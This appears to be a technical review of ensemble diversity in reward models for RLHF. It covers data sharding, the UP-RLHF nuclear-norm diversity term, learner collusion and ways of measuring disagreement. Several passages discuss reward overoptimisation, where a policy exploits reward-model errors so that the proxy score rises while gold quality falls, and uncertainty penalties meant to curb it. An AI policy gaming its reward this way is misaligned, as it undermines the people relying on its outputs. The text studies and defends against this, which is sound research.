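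Training the members of a reward-model ensemble with different settings can inflate their measured disagreement. A member with a higher learning rate may score answers on a larger scale, say from −6 to 6 when the others use −3 to 3. The standard deviation of the members' scores would then be large for many answers even if all members ranked them identically. Bringing the scores to a common scale would remove this effect, but not the disagreement that arises when badly chosen settings make one member worse than the others.

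### Different data for different members

Members that train on the same comparisons learn from the same labelling mistakes, such as an annotator picking the worse of two answers, even if their random starts differ. Training members on different comparisons makes some of the resulting errors specific to each member, so averaging the members' scores can reduce these errors and the spread of their scores can reveal them.

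Bootstrapping makes members differ by resampling the training data. *POETS* draws a random weight for every example and every policy from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. About 37% of the weights are zero, so each policy learns from about 63% of the examples, some of which count two or more times. To test whether this mattered, *POETS* moved the weights gradually towards 1, where all policies see the same data, and found that diversity depended strongly on the resampling. Without it, the policies would have differed only through their random A matrices.

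Resampling reduces the effective amount of data. With Poisson weights, a simple weighted average is about as noisy as an unweighted one from half as many examples. Two members still share much of their data, since each uses about 63% of the comparisons that the other uses.

Disjoint shards remove this overlap. *Adapter Thickets* (Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan, 2026) tested them on policies that solve mathematics and programming problems. The researchers split 2,000 training problems at random into 2, 4, 8 or 16 equal shards and trained one rank-64 adapter on each. A program checked the answers and supplied the reward. For comparison, they trained a single adapter on all 2,000 problems, with the same total amount of training as all the shard adapters combined. They repeated the main experiments with three random seeds on four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

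At test time, each method produced 160 answers per problem, and for mathematics, the most common one was used as the final answer. The shard adapters beat the single fully trained adapter in all 16 combinations of model and number of shards, by 1.2 to 5.5 percentage points with 16 shards. The shard adapters' errors were also less correlated than those of repeated samples from the single adapter in all 32 settings across mathematics and programming.

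The experiment shows that the shard adapters made usefully different errors, but not how much of this came from splitting the data, because it had no ensemble in which several adapters each trained on all the problems. The shard adapters also trained for fewer steps, which by itself seems to help. When Williams and colleagues stopped the single adapter after about as many steps as one shard adapter receives, it won half of the comparisons against two and four shards.

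With 8 or 16 shards, the early-stopped adapter did worse, but the learning rate may explain part of this. The learning rate warms up over the first 5% of a run, which is about 25 steps for the single adapter. For the 16-shard comparison, Williams and colleagues used the single adapter from step 25, so it had probably trained entirely at a reduced learning rate. A shard adapter trained for 31 or 32 steps would finish its warm-up after one or two steps.

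The way the data is split into shards seems to matter little. Williams and colleagues compared random shards with shards split by subject, such as algebra and geometry, using seven adapters with 184 problems each. The average error correlation differed by at most 0.01 on every model, and random shards gave slightly better votes, though they used only one seed. Splitting preference data by annotator might have a larger effect, because people can disagree about the same answer, whereas a mathematics problem has one correct solution.

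Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, give a second example of members that start identical and diverge because of their data. They trained several policies on problems without known solutions and computed the reward from how well their answers agreed. In one version, each policy learned from different problems, while in the other, all policies learned from the same problems but from different sampled answers. Using different problems produced a larger gap between the accuracy of the ensemble's majority answer and the average accuracy of its members.

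Tan and colleagues tracked this gap during training. It rose from 0.5 percentage points at the start to 4.9 after 40% of training, then fell to 2.1 by the end. The difference between the policies' answer distributions fell by only 14% from its peak, while the gap shrank by 58%. The policies still gave different answers late in training, but these differences helped the majority vote much less, possibly because agreement across the whole ensemble determined every policy's reward. This could gradually have taught the policies the same mistakes even though they trained on different problems. Reward models trained on human labels do not have this feedback loop.

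### The price of splitting, and what carries over to reward models

Splitting leaves each member with less data. In *Adapter Thickets*, the loss was clearest on the two models that training improved most, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training one adapter on all the problems raised the accuracy of a single answer by 7.3 and 9.7 percentage points. The shard adapters kept these shares of the gain:

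| Number of shards | Problems per adapter | Share of the gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,000 | 94–95% |
| 4 | 500 | 85–91% |
| 8 | 250 | 77–78% |
| 16 | 125 | 63–70% |

Tan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they divided a fixed number of sampled answers among more policies. With two, four and eight policies, the gap between the ensemble and its average member grew from 3.8 to 4.5 and 5.1 points. The extra diversity barely changed average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 37.5%, 37.6% and 37.2%. Each of the eight policies produced only two answers per problem, and their individual errors offset the benefit.

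Both studies concern policies that generate answers, and some of their advantages do not carry over to reward models. A policy can give a different answer each time it runs. Training it on checked problems tends to reduce that variety, but short training on a shard preserves some of it. A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so short training has no such variety to preserve. Stopping early also leaves the reward model closer to the shared backbone, which Wang and colleagues found can remove the benefit of an ensemble. Reward models on small shards may therefore need several passes over their few comparisons to diverge, at the risk of memorising them.

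Splitting the data among members should also work for adapters, since those that start from one backbone will learn partly different things from different data. With a large preference dataset, each member may lose little by training on only a share of it. *RewardUQ* uses about 62,000 comparisons in its main setting, which would leave 7,750 for each of eight members. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule, the achievable gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so each member would lose about 10% of that gain. This is only a rough guide, because the rule describes general growth rather than any particular model. The loss would be larger for a small dataset, or for one with few examples of some kinds of prompt.

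Averaging the members doesn't necessarily make up for the loss. In the simplest statistical models, the average of eight estimates, each from an eighth of the data, has the same random error as one estimate from all the data. Splitting is then no more accurate than using a single well-trained model, and averaging doesn't remove weaknesses that every member has because its shard is small. The benefit of splitting is that disagreement between members is more informative, because it reflects how much the scores would change if the developers had collected other comparisons.

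If eight members were trained on disjoint shards of the data and their errors were independent, the standard deviation between members would be almost three times the random error in their mean (√8 ≈ 2.8). A penalty coefficient tuned for members that share all their data would then probably be too large.

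## Can members be trained to differ?

Developers can add a term to the training loss that rewards differences between members. Zhai and colleagues did this in uncertainty-penalized RLHF (UP-RLHF), where the term rewards differences between the members' A matrices rather than their scores. It raised accuracy slightly on one of two tasks. The full method also produced better policies, but the experiments don't show how much the term contributed.

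### Rewarding different A matrices

Suppose N members each have an adapter of rank r on the same weight matrix of the backbone. Member n has a matrix Aₙ with r rows and d columns. Zhai and colleagues stack these matrices vertically into one matrix S with Nr rows and d columns.

If all members have the same Aₙ, the stack S repeats the same r rows N times, so its rank is at most r. If all the rows are linearly independent, its rank is Nr. The rank therefore indicates how much the matrices differ, but it takes only whole-number values, so gradient training cannot raise it gradually. Zhai and colleagues replace it with the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values s₁, s₂ and so on of S. The singular values measure the strength of S along its main directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

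Making every entry of S larger would also raise the nuclear norm. To prevent this, they divide it by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values:

D = (s₁ + s₂ + …) / √(s₁² + s₂² + …).

Doubling every entry of S leaves D unchanged. D is high when S has many singular values of similar size. Two singular values of 1 and 1 give D = 1.41, while 1.4 and 0.2 give only 1.13.

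The training objective adds D, averaged over the adapted weight matrices, to the preference term:

log σ(mean r(y⁺) − mean r(y⁻)) + λ·D.

Here σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry model, the means run over the members, and λ sets the weight of the diversity term. Zhai and colleagues print this formula as a loss, but both terms should be maximised. The first rises towards zero as the preferred answer's lead grows, and the second rises as the A matrices become more different. A program that minimises its loss therefore has to negate both terms.

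Another formula in the UP-RLHF paper averages the members' adapters inside each layer. Taken literally, the formula gives one network with one score. But UP-RLHF measures uncertainty as the standard deviation of N separate scores, so each member must have had its own forward pass, at least when the ensemble was estimating uncertainty.

### Training only the mean score

The preference term contains only the members' mean scores. Let Δₙ be the score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one according to member n. With three members, two very different ensembles can have the same loss:

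| Score differences Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃ | Loss on the mean | Average of the members' own losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 5, 1, −3 | 0.31 | 1.12 |

In the second ensemble, the third member ranks the pair wrongly and with high confidence. Training on the mean does not correct this member more than the others, because the gradient for each member's score difference depends only on the mean and so has the same size, (1 − σ(1))/3 ≈ 0.09. If each member had its own loss, the gradient would be about 0.32 for the third member and about 0.002 for the first.

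Any set of shifts that sum to zero across the members leaves the mean unchanged. When the ensemble is trained on its mean, the preference data therefore determine how good the mean is but not how good each member is. This training removes the signal that would otherwise correct a wrong member, but it doesn't push the members apart.

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, studied this problem in ordinary neural networks. They define diversity as the average of the members' own losses minus the loss of the ensemble, which is 1.12 − 0.31 = 0.81 in the second row above. Rearranging gives

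ensemble loss = average member loss − diversity.

Training can lower the ensemble loss by improving the members or by making them more diverse. Members can appear more diverse just by shifting their outputs in opposite directions, which Jeffares and colleagues call "learner collusion".

Jeffares and colleagues first compared separate and joint training on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They trained ensembles of 3 to 10 networks from scratch, using eight architectures. The combined predictions of separately trained ensembles were more accurate in every comparison, by 4 to 14 percentage points. With five ResNet-18 networks, for example, accuracy was 68.1% with separate training and 62.7% with joint training. These ensembles averaged probabilities, whereas a reward ensemble averages scores before the sigmoid. Joint training also did worse when they averaged scores on the smaller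 image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

To find out why, they trained ensembles to predict numbers from four tables of data. They used a mixed loss,

(1 − β)·(average member loss) + β·(ensemble loss),

so that β = 0 means separate training and β = 1 means joint training. Diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β and rose sharply near 1. Around half of it at β = 1 came from constant offsets, meaning that some members predicted too high on every example and others too low. Removing a few members at random from a jointly trained ensemble also raised its error much more than with smaller values of β, because the remaining offsets no longer cancelled.

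The preference term of UP-RLHF corresponds to β = 1. No one seems to have checked whether its ensemble members develop errors that cancel each other out. Adapters may be less prone to such errors than networks trained from scratch, since they all start from the same function. But the errors could be more harmful in a reward ensemble that uses disagreement as a warning, because the disagreement they cause doesn't indicate that the preference data were insufficient.

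Constant offsets are a particular risk, because the preference loss does not constrain them and they inflate the standard deviation of the raw scores.

The simplest remedy is to give each member its own preference loss and average the scores afterwards. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) does this with ten reward heads on a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, for a total of 20,480 trainable parameters. A developer can still add D to separate losses, since D depends only on the A matrices. An intermediate β may also work, as Jeffares and colleagues found the lowest test loss at intermediate values in some experiments with small image classifiers. But β must not exceed 1, because the loss could then fall without limit as the members moved further apart.

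Leaving out random members in each training batch reduced the artificial diversity but made the individual members weaker, and the two effects cancelled out.

### How accurate the reward models were

Zhai and colleagues tested UP-RLHF on two tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, they built the reward models from OPT-350M, a language model of about 350 million parameters. A fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model served as the gold reward model and relabelled all the comparisons, so the training labels always agreed with the gold scores. For dialogue, they used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and kept the original human labels from Anthropic's data on helpful answers.

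Each ensemble had five members. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons and the expected calibration error (ECE), which should be low if the model's probabilities match how often it is right:

| Backbone | Training method | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT | Full fine-tuning | 0.694 | 0.485 |
| OPT | Adapter ensemble | 0.697 | 0.480 |
| OPT | Adapter ensemble with diversity term | 0.697 | 0.481 |
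| Llama 2 | Full fine-tuning | 0.685 | 0.515 |
| Llama 2 | Adapter ensemble | 0.710 | 0.496 |
| Llama 2 | Adapter ensemble with diversity term | 0.720 | 0.485 |

The diversity term made essentially no difference with OPT and raised accuracy by one percentage point with Llama 2. Zhai and colleagues give no error bars, and a single accuracy figure from 2,000 test pairs would have a standard error of about one point. Testing the ensembles with and without the term on the same pairs makes the difference between them less noisy, but a new training run could still change it.

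The larger gain, from 0.685 to 0.710, is also hard to attribute. The full fine-tuning baseline appears to be a single model, so the comparison changes both the training method and the number of models. Testing a single adapter would have separated the two effects.

Comparing the ensemble with one larger adapter would also have helped, because five adapters of rank r have as many parameters as one of rank 5r. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) reports this kind of comparison within one language model, where several parallel adapters did better on hallucination tests than a single adapter of the same total size.

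A more basic problem with the calibration figures is that they don't measure the calibration of the models' original probabilities. Before computing the ECE, Zhai and colleagues rescaled each model's score differences so that the largest one in the test set corresponded to a probability of 0.99. One extreme pair therefore sets the scale for all the others.

The ECE of 0.515 reported for the fully fine-tuned Llama 2 model is also impossible under their definition, which compares two numbers for each pair. The first is 1 if the model ranks the pair as the label does, and 0 otherwise. The second is the probability that the model gives to the labelled choice, which is above 0.5 if the ranking matches the label and at most 0.5 if it doesn't. The two numbers can't differ by more than 0.5, and neither can their averages within a bin, so the ECE can't exceed 0.5.

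The printed formula for the probability has a sign error, so it gives the probability of the rejected answer. If the code had the same error, values above 0.5 would be possible, but the figures would not measure calibration. The improvement from 0.496 to 0.485 is therefore weak evidence that the diversity term makes the probabilities more reliable.

### Disagreement as the policy changes

Disagreement matters most on answers from a policy that has moved away from its starting point. Zhai and colleagues trained one policy against the ordinary adapter ensemble and another against the ensemble with the diversity term. They recorded the disagreement as each policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew.

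In the ordinary ensemble, disagreement rose quickly between KL divergences of 0 and 50. This made it hard to tell good answers from the over-optimised ones that appeared at divergences of roughly 50 to 100. In the ensemble with the diversity term, disagreement rose more gradually throughout training. This is more useful for a penalty, which should keep growing as the answers get worse.

However, the two curves come from different policies. Each ensemble scored answers from the policy it helped train, and two policies with the same KL divergence can produce quite different answers. Scoring one fixed set of answers with both ensembles would have been a cleaner test. Zhai and colleagues also don't report how accurately a threshold on disagreement would separate good answers from bad.

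### Penalising disagreement during reinforcement learning

The policy optimisation in UP-RLHF uses the reward

r − β₂·(u − ū).

Here r is the ensemble's score, u is the standard deviation of the members' scores, and ū is the average of u over all answers seen so far. Subtracting ū keeps the typical penalty near zero, so an answer loses reward when the members disagree about it more than usual and gains some when they disagree less.

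Zhai and colleagues added the disagreement penalty because they consider the usual KL penalty too weak for bad answers. For a single answer, the KL penalty is proportional to log(π/π₀), where π is the answer's probability under the trained policy and π₀ is its probability under the starting policy. If a bad answer's probability falls from 0.0010 to 0.0008, the logarithm is −0.22 and the penalty becomes a small bonus. If the reward model also overrates the answer, the KL penalty does nothing to stop the policy from learning it. Disagreement depends on the answer itself, so it can be high even when the policy's probability for that answer has barely changed.

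They also changed the KL penalty, minimising the square of log(π/π₀) directly by gradient descent instead of subtracting the penalty from the reward. The square is never negative, so lowering an answer's probability no longer produces a bonus.

In the summarisation task, a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT policy was trained with four random seeds. Optimising the ensemble's mean score still led to clear overoptimisation, even though the ensemble was trained with the diversity term. The gold score rose and then fell while the ensemble's score kept rising. With the disagreement penalty, disagreement stayed within a narrow range and the gold score no longer declined.

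The policy trained with the penalty had a lower reward-model score but a higher gold score. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages all unfamiliar answers, including good ones. They list this as a limitation, along with the extra time needed to compute the nuclear norm.

UP-RLHF as a whole also reached higher gold scores than ordinary RLHF on both tasks. For dialogue, the gold model was SteamSHP-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. It was smaller than the 7-billion-parameter reward models, but Zhai and colleagues chose it because its training data were more extensive. The ordinary RLHF baseline used a fully fine-tuned reward model and had neither the diversity term nor the disagreement penalty, so the two methods differ in several ways at once.

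The experiments don't include a policy trained with the disagreement penalty on an ordinary adapter ensemble, so they support penalising disagreement but don't show that the diversity term is necessary. The penalty might have prevented the decline just as well with members that differed only in their random initialisation.

### What the ratio measures

D has a simple upper limit. For a matrix with Nr rows, and at least as many columns, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

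s₁ + s₂ + … ≤ √(Nr) · √(s₁² + s₂² + …),

so D cannot exceed √(Nr). With five members of rank 8, the limit is √40 ≈ 6.32. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, prove what the A matrices look like at this maximum when they all have the same Frobenius norm. Each member responds to its own r input directions, which are at right angles to those of every other member, and responds to all of them equally strongly.

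A standard approximation puts D for random matrices at about 99.9% of its limit when the 40 rows have 4,096 independent entries each. With rank 32, the stack has 160 rows, and the figure is still about 99.5%. The diversity term therefore has almost no room to increase D at the start of training.

Yet all members compute the same change at that point, because every B is zero. D is nearly at its maximum while the adapters have no effect. If the members' heads are also equal, they all give the same scores.

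Adapters can also have opposite effects when D is low. Suppose all members have the same A but different B matrices. D is then at most √8 ≈ 2.83, less than half of its limit. Still, one member can have the matrix B and another −B, so that whatever one adapter adds to a layer's output, the other subtracts. The one real restriction on these members is that they all respond to the same eight input directions, so in the first adapted layer none of them can react to any part of the input outside these directions.

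D can also change when the model doesn't. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

BA = (BG⁻¹)(GA).

Replacing A with GA and B with BG⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, leaves the adapter's product unchanged, and therefore every score. But it can change D. If five members have A matrices that maximise D, multiplying one row of each A by 10 and dividing the matching column of B by 10 lowers D from 6.32 to 3.67, even though every member's scores stay the same.

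These cases, all for five members of rank 8, show how loosely D is tied to behaviour:

| A matrices | B matrices | D | Effect of the adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonal across members | All zero | 6.32 | None, so they are all the same |
| Orthogonal, one row of each multiplied by 10 | Matching column divided by 10 | 3.67 | Unchanged by the rescaling |
| Identical, all rows equally strong | Different | 2.83 | Can be opposite |
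| Orthogonal across members, each with only one active direction | Different | 2.24 | Can differ strongly |

In the last row, every member responds to a different direction, but D is lower than for five identical A matrices. D increases when members differ from one another, but also when each member spreads its strength over all r directions, so we can't tell the two effects apart from D alone.

Once training has given every B full rank, members with the same product BA must have A matrices that span the same r directions, so D cannot exceed √r. In the example, a D above 2.83 therefore shows that the five weight changes are not all identical. The members could still give nearly identical scores, because almost orthogonal weight changes can have similar effects on an answer's score.

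### Keeping the adapters from aligning

The diversity term can still help later in training by preserving the differences between the A matrices that came from their random initialization. All members learn from the same comparisons, so their gradients may pull these matrices towards the same input directions, and the term opposes this.

It begins to act strongly only when the matrices are already quite similar. Suppose that every pair of members has the same cosine similarity between corresponding rows of their A matrices, while rows in different positions stay orthogonal. For five members of rank 8, D is then:

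| Cosine between members | D | Share of the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.32 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 6.30 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.77 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 4.31 | 68% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 45% |

A cosine of 0.5 lowers D by only 9%. With a small λ, the members could become considerably more alike before the term had much effect.

Riaz and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the term can matter, although they trained ensembles of policies, not reward models. Their method searches for better solutions to mathematical problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square. It uses five rank-16 adapters on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and gives extra reward to answers on which the adapters' next-word predictions disagree. All five adapters learn from the same sampled answers.

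In early runs without a diversity term, the A matrices aligned within two to three epochs, with pairwise cosines approaching 1. The diversity term added later was the nuclear norm of the stacked A matrices. In the circle-packing test, average disagreement in the last epoch was 0.022 with the term and 0.0000066 without it, a ratio of more than 3,000. The best solution also improved slightly with the term, from 2.6302 to 2.6359. Each result comes from a single random seed.

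The alignment happened surprisingly quickly. According to the paper, a full run has six gradient steps, and at its learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, the AdamW optimiser typically moves each entry of A by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per step. The entries of a usual random A with 4,096 columns have a typical size of about 0.01. Two steps would change them by around 1%, far too little to align matrices that started out unrelated.

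One possible explanation is that the adapters began with the same A matrix. The paper mentions a "shared LoRA initialisation", though this could mean only that their starting values were drawn from the same random distribution. If the adapters did start identical, the experiment shows that they need some source of difference, which independent random starts might have provided without an extra term.

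Alignment of the A matrices is more plausible in a long training run. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a thousand AdamW steps in a consistent direction could move an entry by 0.05, several times its initial size. Zhai and colleagues suspected that ordinary adapter members were too alike, but they don't report D during training, with or without their term. A developer could record D for an ordinary ensemble before adding the term. If D stayed near its limit, the matrices would not be aligning, and the term could do little to make the members' scores more different.

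Riaz and colleagues left out the method's division by the Frobenius norm. The raw nuclear norm also rises when the entries of A grow, so their term partly rewards size. They applied it only to A because penalising both matrices made training unstable. A change in the scale of one matrix could cancel a change in the other without making the adapters more different.

### Other ways to encourage differences

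Most later work on diverse adapters has purposes other than scoring answers. *SOS-LoRA*, for example, uses a small penalty during training to keep the adapters' input directions different, but its adapters work inside one model, so they produce a single output rather than separate outputs that could disagree. There seems to be no independent replication of the UP-RLHF reward-model results.

A term that compared the products BA would avoid two weaknesses of D. It would count all adapters as identical while every B is zero, and rescaling A against B would not affect it. It need not be expensive either. The overlap between the products of members i and j is

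trace((BᵢᵀBⱼ)(AⱼAᵢᵀ)),

and both factors are only r × r matrices, so the program never has to build the full products. Such a term would still measure weights and not scores, however.

Rewarding different outputs is more direct, but it can make the members worse. Jeffares and colleagues describe earlier methods that keep a separate loss for each network and add a term for how much their predictions differ. The ensemble loss equals the average member loss minus diversity, so rewarding differences improves the combined prediction only if diversity rises by more than the average member loss.

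Making the members of a reward ensemble less accurate might be worthwhile if their disagreement became a better warning of errors. Disagreement would then have to grow mainly on answers that the reward models misjudge. A training term that rewards disagreement everywhere does not specifically encourage this, because the members can satisfy it by giving arbitrary scores to answers that the preference data do not cover. A good test would compare disagreement with scoring errors on the same answers, before and after adding the term.

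The form of the adapter may also affect diversity. An ordinary adapter adds a low-rank matrix to the shared weights. *LoMETab* (2026), a method for predicting from tables of data, instead multiplies each shared weight by a number close to 1 and takes these numbers from a low-rank matrix that differs between members:

Wₙ = W ∘ (1 + AₙBₙᵀ).

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. With the same number of members and the same rank, the additive version soon settled at low diversity, while the members of the multiplicative version kept making different predictions. One possible reason is that the multiplied matrix can differ from W by a change of much higher rank. These networks learned their shared weights from scratch, so the result may not carry over to adapters on a frozen language model. The multiplicative form would also need more computation or memory, because the program could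 no longer calculate Wx once for all members and add a small correction for each.

Another approach is to train many members and keep a useful subset. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) tested this with adapted models that predict brain activity. A selected group of 15 scored 0.3465 on validation data, within 0.0018 of the full ensemble, using one seventeenth of the computation. Adapters take so little storage that a developer could do the same with reward models, although training each candidate still takes time.

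In the same experiments, models that differed more from the others tended to be weaker individually, with a correlation of 0.74. Changing the random seed, the adapter's rank, the choice of layers or the subset of training data added little diversity, and most of the useful differences came from using different model architectures. All members of an adapter ensemble share one backbone, so they can't differ in backbone architecture. If reward models behave like the models in these experiments, selecting among adapters can remove weak or redundant members but can't add the differences that separate backbones would provide.

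## How is diversity between members measured?

A measure of diversity can compare the members' weights, their scores, the choices based on those scores, or their errors. The results can conflict. For example, two members can give quite different scores but make the same mistakes.

Weights are the easiest to compare because this requires no data. If two members change a backbone matrix by ΔWᵢ and ΔWⱼ, the cosine between the changes is

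trace(ΔWᵢᵀΔWⱼ) / (‖ΔWᵢ‖ · ‖ΔWⱼ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Like the nuclear-norm ratio of UP-RLHF, this cosine can mislead because some weight changes have no effect on behaviour. If one adapter has a large component that responds only to an input direction that never occurs in real text, the cosine falls although no score changes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, prefer functional measures, which look only at inputs and outputs. These are easier to interpret, and they also work across architectures, so a developer could use them to compare an adapter ensemble with an ensemble of full models.

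### Comparing scores

The usual functional measure for reward models is the standard deviation of the members' scores for one answer:

u(x, y) = √( Σᵢ (rᵢ(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² / (k − 1) ),

where r̄ is the mean of the k scores. It requires only prompts and answers, but it is reliable only if all members score on the same scale. Here is an invented example with three answers to one prompt:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
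| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Member 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Standard deviation of raw scores | 1.53 | 1.73 | 2.08 |
| After centring | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| After centring and rescaling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three members rank the answers A, B, C, but the standard deviations of the raw scores across members are large because member 2 scores every answer three points higher than member 1, and member 3 uses a scale twice as wide. Centring removes the offset by subtracting each member's average score for the prompt, which is 3 for member 2 and 0 for the others. Dividing member 3's scores by two then removes the remaining difference.

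Comparing score differences also removes the offset, leaving A ahead of B by 1, 1 and 2 points across the three members. Either method needs at least two answers to each prompt. If PPO produces only one, a developer could subtract each member's score for a fixed reference answer, but the result would include any disagreement between the members' scores for the reference.

*RewardUQ* calls its centring term a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. The term reduces the offsets, but some may remain, so they are still worth checking for after training. Afrin and Shihab put all members on a common scale by subtracting each member's average score and dividing by a scale factor, both estimated on separate data. This does not remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

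The scale of the scores is less arbitrary than their offset because it affects the predicted probability that people prefer one answer to another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this probability is 73% for an answer that leads by one point and 88% for one that leads by two. Members 1 and 3 therefore rank the answers the same way but with different confidence. Rescaling makes sense if the scores are used only to rank answers, but it hides this difference. Replacing scores with ranks isn't a general solution either, since Afrin and Shihab warn that ranks alone don't justify adding or averaging values across members.

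Pairwise correlation avoids both problems, since it doesn't change when one member adds a constant or multiplies all its scores by a positive number. For members i and j it is

corr(rᵢ, rⱼ) = cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) / (sdᵢ · sdⱼ),

calculated over a set of answers. Pooling answers to different prompts can make it misleading. Suppose one member scores two answers to an easy prompt 5 and 6, and two answers to a hard prompt −5 and −6. Another member gives 6 and 5, then −6 and −5. Over all four answers the correlation is 0.98, because both members give higher scores on the easy prompt. Within each prompt it is −1, and they would choose opposite answers every time. Afrin and Shihab describe a related finding from an audit by Landesberg (2026) on 5,000 prompts. A judge's overall correlation with the labels greatly overstated how useful its scores were for choosing among four answers to the same prompt.

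Eisenstein and colleagues compared how reward models ranked answers to the same prompt. Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, they sampled five summaries per post from the policy. For each pair of reward models, they then calculated the Spearman correlation, which uses ranks instead of scores. The average correlation fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower for models with different pretraining seeds. Ranks can exaggerate disagreement when answers are nearly equal. If each of two members gives all five summaries scores within 0.05 points of one another, they agree that the summaries are about equally good, but their rank correlation could be close to zero.

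### Comparing decisions and errors

For best-of-n, the relevant measure is how often members give their highest score to different answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that two reward models with different pretraining seeds did so more than half the time when scoring 16 answers, on both summarisation and dialogue. This measure needs no labels, but it counts a disagreement even when the two answers are equally good.

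With labels, it becomes possible to check whether members fail on the same examples. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, studied ten measures for classifiers whose outputs are either right or wrong. A reward model is such a classifier when it chooses the better of two answers. For two members and N labelled pairs, let N₁₁ be the number of pairs that both get right, N₀₀ the number that both get wrong, and N₁₀ and N₀₁ the numbers that only the first or only the second gets right. Four of the measures are:

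- disagreement rate = (N₁₀ + N₀₁) / N
- both-wrong rate = N₀₀ / N
- error correlation = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / √((N₁₁ + N₁₀)(N₀₁ + N₀₀)(N₁₁ + N₀₁)(N₁₀ + N₀₀))
- kappa = 1 − (average disagreement rate) / (2p(1 − p)), where p is the members' average accuracy.

The first three measures each describe a pair of members, so they have to be averaged over all pairs. Kappa describes the whole ensemble and corrects for accuracy. Independent members with accuracy p disagree on a share 2p(1 − p) of the examples. Kappa is 0 if the members disagree that often, negative if they disagree more often, and 1 if they never disagree.

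Suppose three members are each right on 7 of 10 pairs, and the ensemble decides by majority vote:

| Pairs that members 1, 2 and 3 get wrong | Disagreement | Both wrong | Error correlation | Vote right on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {1,2,3}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 7 of 10 |
| {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {7,8,9} | 0.60 | 0 | −0.43 | 10 of 10 |
| Independent errors, on average | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0 | 78.4% |
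| {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {3,4,5} | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 6 of 10 |

In the first row, at least two members fail on each of pairs 1, 2 and 3, so the vote is no better than a single member. In the second row, no two members fail on the same pair, so the other two always outvote the one that is wrong. If errors are independent, all three members are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the vote is right with probability 0.784. Kappa equals the average error correlation in every row because all members have the same accuracy.

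The ensemble in the last row is more diverse than the first by every one of these measures, yet its vote is worse. Both ensembles have nine individual failures, but in the last one, four pairs have exactly two failures each, which is just enough to lose the vote. In the first, all three members fail on pairs 1 and 2, so the third failure on each pair does no extra harm. Kuncheva and Whitaker give a more extreme example with 30 cases and three classifiers that are each right on 18. The average error correlation is slightly negative, at −0.06, but the vote is right on only 17.

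Disagreement and error correlation also stay the same if every right decision becomes wrong and vice versa. In the second ensemble, this would lower each member's accuracy from 70% to 30% and the vote's accuracy from 100% to 0%, but the disagreement rate would stay at 0.60.

Kuncheva and Whitaker tested how well the diversity measures predict the benefit of voting. In simulations where all members had about the same accuracy and all pairs were about equally dependent, every measure closely tracked voting's accuracy gain over the best member, with absolute rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. The relationship was much weaker on real data. They built 14,700 ensembles by dividing ten measurements of breast tissue among three simple classifiers in different ways. The correlation with voting's accuracy gain was 0.33 for the disagreement rate and −0.21 for the error correlation. It was 0.18 for the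 both-wrong rate, although it should be negative because voting should help more when members fail together less often.

Shipp and Kuncheva found a reasonable correlation between the both-wrong rate and the accuracy of a majority vote. They expected this because the both-wrong rate depends partly on how accurate the members are. Inaccurate members often fail together and also produce an inaccurate vote. The measure can therefore indicate which ensemble is more accurate without showing how much diversity improved its accuracy.

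Adapter members trained with the same recipe probably have similar accuracies, so they may be more like the simulated classifiers than the tissue classifiers. But ensembles of such members may also differ little in diversity, and Kuncheva and Whitaker doubt that diversity measures can detect small gains.

Diversity measures based only on whether each member prefers the better answer ignore the size of the score differences. These differences matter because a reward ensemble usually averages scores instead of counting votes. If two members score the better answer higher by 0.2 and 0.1 points and the third scores it lower by 2, a majority vote picks the better answer, but averaging picks the worse one.

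### Correcting for accuracy and confidence

Two accurate models agree often even if their errors are independent, simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues start from an earlier measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

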